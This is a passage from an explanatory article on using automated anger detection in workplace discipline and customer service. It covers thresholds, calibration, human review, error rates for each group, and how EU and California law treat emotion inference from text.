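Disciplining an employee calls for a high threshold. If punishing a calm person is 50 times as bad as overlooking an angry one, the threshold is 50 / 51, or 98%. The factor of 50 is a guess, and employers have a reason to guess too low, because a wrongful warning mostly harms the employee while a miss harms the employer. This is less of a problem in customer service, where both kinds of mistake eventually cost the company money.

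Discipline raises a further difficulty because anger isn't misconduct. An employer has grounds to act on a threat or an insult and can point to the sentence that contains it. The p in the decision rule should therefore be the probability that the employee broke a workplace rule. Many angry messages break none, such as a furious but civil e-mail about unpaid overtime.

#### Why the probability has to be real

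The rule compares p with a fixed number, so it fails if the tool's score isn't a probability, as VADER's isn't. Language models do report a percentage, but most of them are overconfident about emotion. Under the correction that Ibrahim and Zaki calculated for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stated 98% is really about 76%, and a true 98% would need a stated confidence of 99.9998%. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, so in practice nothing short of a flat 100 would do. (The correction comes from other tasks, so it is only a rough guide for anger.)

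Calibration also breaks when the base rate changes. If a tool is perfectly calibrated on test messages, half of them angry, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is angry. In an inbox where 5% of messages are angry, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of anger. Scores can be corrected this way if angry messages in the inbox resemble those in the test and the same holds for calm messages.

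A company with limited staff can sometimes avoid the problem. If its experienced agents can take 50 calls a day, it can give them the 50 calls with the highest scores, which only requires the scores to be in the right order. A company can't use this method to discipline staff, because there would always be a top 50, however calm the staff were.

### Safeguards

#### Human review

Most organisations respond to the risk of false alarms by having a person check the flags. Treating the reviewer as another imperfect test gives an estimate of how much this helps. At a false positive rate of 25%, the tool flags 40 angry and about 238 calm messages in every 1,000, so 14% of its flags are right. A reviewer who confirms 80% of the angry ones and 20% of the calm ones leaves 32 angry and about 48 calm messages, which raises the share of correct flags to 40%. Most confirmed flags are still wrong, and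 the share of angry messages found falls from 80% to 64%.

The calculation assumes that the flag doesn't influence the reviewer. People tend to trust a machine's output too much, which is known as automation bias. If this bias leads a reviewer to confirm 95% of the angry messages and 60% of the calm ones, only 21% of the confirmed flags are right and the review has achieved little. A company can check for this bias by having reviewers label a mixture of flagged and unflagged messages, sometimes with the flags visible and sometimes without, and comparing the answers.

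Even an unbiased reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence has the same information as the tool and will often make the same mistake. Review is more useful when the reviewer has additional information, such as the earlier conversation (which would have explained the message in the Tennessee arrest), the history of the case or an answer from the person concerned.

The EU's Court of Justice called for this kind of review in a more serious setting in 2022, when it ruled on software that searches airline passenger records for possible terrorists and other serious criminals. According to the European Commission's account, the court required a person to check every match individually, using objective criteria, to catch false positives and prevent discrimination. Objective criteria would be difficult to apply to anger. A reviewer can check whether a passenger's name matches a suspect's, but there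 is often no comparable fact that settles whether someone was angry.

#### Sending uncertain cases onward

Having people check every message is expensive, so many systems send them only the doubtful ones. A message is doubtful when its probability is close to the threshold for acting, and the usual mistake is to look for probabilities near 50% instead. If a help desk's threshold is 9%, a message with a 50% chance of being angry is an easy case, and the help desk would pass it to a person anyway.

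In disciplinary cases, referral for review can prevent a serious error. Suppose a wrongful warning counts as a loss of 50 units, a miss as 1 and a careful review as 0.5, and that review always reaches the right answer. Review then has the lowest expected loss when p is between 50% and 99%. Below that range, the loss from review exceeds the expected loss from misses, and above it, the expected loss from wrongful warnings. Reviews of anger are sometimes wrong, so in practice the upper limit should be dropped and no warning should be based on a score alone.

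Referral fails when the tool is confidently wrong, as the decision model Jev often was about emotion, because those messages never reach a reviewer.

#### Testing on the company's own messages

Published error rates come from other people's messages, so a company needs to measure its own. The quickest useful test is to have people check 100 randomly chosen flags. If 14 are right, the share of all flags that are right is probably between 7% and 21%. That is too low to justify disciplining anyone over a flag, but it doesn't quite settle whether the flags are accurate enough for a help desk with a threshold of 9%.

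A company can measure its false alarms long before it can measure the anger it misses. If 1.4% of unflagged messages are angry, a random sample of 300 will contain about four angry ones, and a company that happens to find two or seven still knows little about its recall. This is a bigger problem for a crisis service, where misses matter more, than for an employer.

The same method can replace calibrated probabilities. The company sorts messages into bands by score, labels some from each band and acts on every band where the share of angry messages exceeds its threshold. With around 300 labels per band, it can estimate a 9% share to within about 3 percentage points. It has to repeat the labelling when the model, the instruction or its customers change.

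#### Error rates for each group

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. An overall rate of 10% may mean 10% for everyone, or 7% for nine people in ten and 37% for the tenth. Only separate rates for each group can distinguish these cases.

Equal error rates across groups can also conflict with equal precision, the share of flags that are right. Suppose a tool has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for two groups, but 5% of the messages are angry in one group and 20% in the other. Its precision is then 30% in the first group and 67% in the second. The only ways to make precision equal are to change the error rates for one group or to find a tool that makes almost no errors. A company has to decide which kind of equality it wants. When a flag can hurt the writer, equal false positive rates seem the better choice, because the false positive rate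 is the chance that a calm person's message gets flagged.

To calculate separate rates, a company needs to know who belongs to which group, and European law gives special protection to data about race or ethnic origin. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, widened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For dialect, an employer could instead score the dialect features in a sample of messages without knowing anything about their senders, as Dorn and colleagues did with tweets.

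### European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording of the ban doesn't mention faces, voices or any other type of data, so an employer that scores the mood of staff chat messages might think it is breaking the law.

In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission reads the ban more narrowly, limiting it to inferences from biometric data, which it defines broadly as data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The Commission wants the ban to have a similar scope to the Act's rules on "emotion recognition systems", which the Act defines as systems that use biometric data. In the guidelines' examples, the ban does not cover a system that infers emotions from written text to determine the tone of an article, but it does cover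 one that infers them from the way a person types.

The guidelines also exclude, without qualification, every system that infers emotions or sentiments from data that isn't biometric, which covers workplace chat. The first example alone would not settle that case, because the tone of an article differs from the mood of an employee. The table applies the Commission's reading to five uses. The first and last rows follow from the general exclusion, and the other three are close to the guidelines' examples.

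| Use | Data | Within the emotion ban? | High-risk as emotion recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer scores the mood of staff e-mails | Words | No | No |
| Employer infers stress from how staff type | Keystrokes | Yes | – |
| Call centre tracks its agents' anger | Voice | Yes | – |
| Call centre tracks its customers' anger | Voice | No | Yes |
| Help desk scores customers' messages | Words | No | No |

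A product that analyzes both the words of a message and how fast someone typed it uses biometric data and would fall under the workplace ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that reads only the transcript of a phone call. The transcript is text, but it is made from a voice recording, and the guidelines give no example of such software.

The safety and medical exceptions are narrow. The Commission doesn't accept software that detects burnout or depression among staff as a medical use, so an employer may not look for burnout in employees' voices. On the Commission's reading, the same employer may look for it in their e-mails without breaching this ban. That is odd, because the Act's recitals justify the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and generalises poorly, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The evidence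 on dialect, sarcasm and specialist vocabulary supports the same criticism of emotion recognition in text.

A better defence of the distinction is that people choose their words but have little control over their voice or typing rhythm, and an employer can usually read work e-mails anyway. This argument is fairly strong for formal e-mails but weaker for software that reads every casual message in a team chat, which no manager had time to do.

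The Commission's reading isn't final either, because its guidelines are non-binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025) and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A court could decide that the ban means what its wording suggests. An employer that relies on the guidelines when buying a text-based tool takes that risk, though it is probably small.

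#### High-risk duties and the 2026 amendments

A text tool that the ban doesn't cover can still count as high-risk, which brings heavier duties. It wouldn't qualify as emotion recognition, because that entry in the Act's list (Annex III) uses the biometric definition. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission seems to take the same approach to a neighbouring entry, on sorting people by sensitive characteristics. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that scanning text for extreme political opinions falls outside that entry because it doesn't use biometrics.

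Annex III also covers employment and education, however, regardless of the type of data. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that under the draft a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human makes the final one. Software that scans chats for bullying managers, and whose flags lead to investigations, could well qualify. A weekly mood score for a whole department is less likely to qualify, at least until someone uses it to make a decision about an individual.

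An organisation that uses a high-risk system has to put competent people in charge of it. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission describes overseers who are trained to interpret the output, aware of automation bias and authorised to stop the system. A footnote in the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adds an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights and a right to an explanation of decisions. The footnote concerns face-matching systems, but the articles it cites also cover other high-risk uses, with some exceptions.

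These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed the rules for Annex III uses, including employment and education. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also added two bans alongside the one on emotion recognition, but they concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so the Commission's guidelines still determine how the emotion recognition ban applies to text.

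#### Data protection and platform workers

Data-protection law applies in the meantime, and the Commission stresses that this is true whether or not the AI Act bans a system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour, reliability or performance at work. An anger score attached to an employee's name fits that definition. An employer needs a lawful reason for the processing and must tell people about it. People also have a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A help desk that uses a score to choose who answers a customer first is unlikely to come near that limit, but a school that suspended students automatically would cross it.

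People who work through apps, such as those for delivery and taxi services, have stronger protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which applies from December 2026 according to the Commission's guidelines. Article 7, reproduced by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), forbids these platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban is not limited to biometric data, so on its wording it covers a courier's written messages. A separate clause protects private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. A delivery platform therefore may not score its couriers' chats for anger, while an ordinary employer is subject only to the GDPR and, from late 2027, the high-risk rules.

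### California

Few American rules deal with emotion detection in text, but California adopted one on 30 September 2026. *AB 1883* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers to use an AI-based surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state. It defines a surveillance tool to include anything that collects employees' communications by means other than direct observation by a person. On that wording, software that scores staff e-mails for anger is illegal in California, although the European Commission would allow it. The penalty is up to $500 per violation. The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

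Legislators seem to have widened the law before passing it. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version mentions a definition of emotion recognition technology that required the analysis of biometric data, and the final law has no such definition. A defendant could still argue that legislators had voices and faces in mind, since their main example was software that monitored the tone of call-centre workers. An employer that uses a simple word list might also argue that a program with fixed rules doesn't "infer" anything and so isn't artificial intelligence under the law.

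The safety exception is the largest uncertainty. A May 2026 version allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool didn't use AI to infer emotions (California Assembly, *AB 1883*, 2026). The final text simply states that the section doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". A vendor that scans workplace chat for signs of violence will probably rely on that phrase, and a court may have to decide how far it reaches.

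According to the Assembly's analysis, labour groups warned that such tools may wrongly tag some forms of speech as "aggressive", a concern that the results for AAVE support. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that a blanket ban would stop legitimate uses, including tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. A tool can flag threats and insults from what an employee wrote without inferring a mood, and it seems to remain legal if its vendor builds it that way, which partly answers the objection. What an employee wrote is also more useful for discipline than an inferred mood.

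A companion law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies from 1 July 2027 to scores of every kind. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result. The employer may not use a result that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used.

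This matters for customer service, where a company may judge its agents by how angry their customers' messages are. Agents who handle cancellations would then look worse than agents who handle refunds. The emotion ban probably doesn't cover this practice, because the tool detects the customers' feelings, not the employees', but the second law applies as soon as a low score leads to a warning.

The weak point in the law is that it lets the data that produced a score count as corroboration. It also suggests manager evaluations, personnel files, examples of the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses, which could add information. But a manager could meet the requirement by rereading the flagged message and agreeing that it is hostile.
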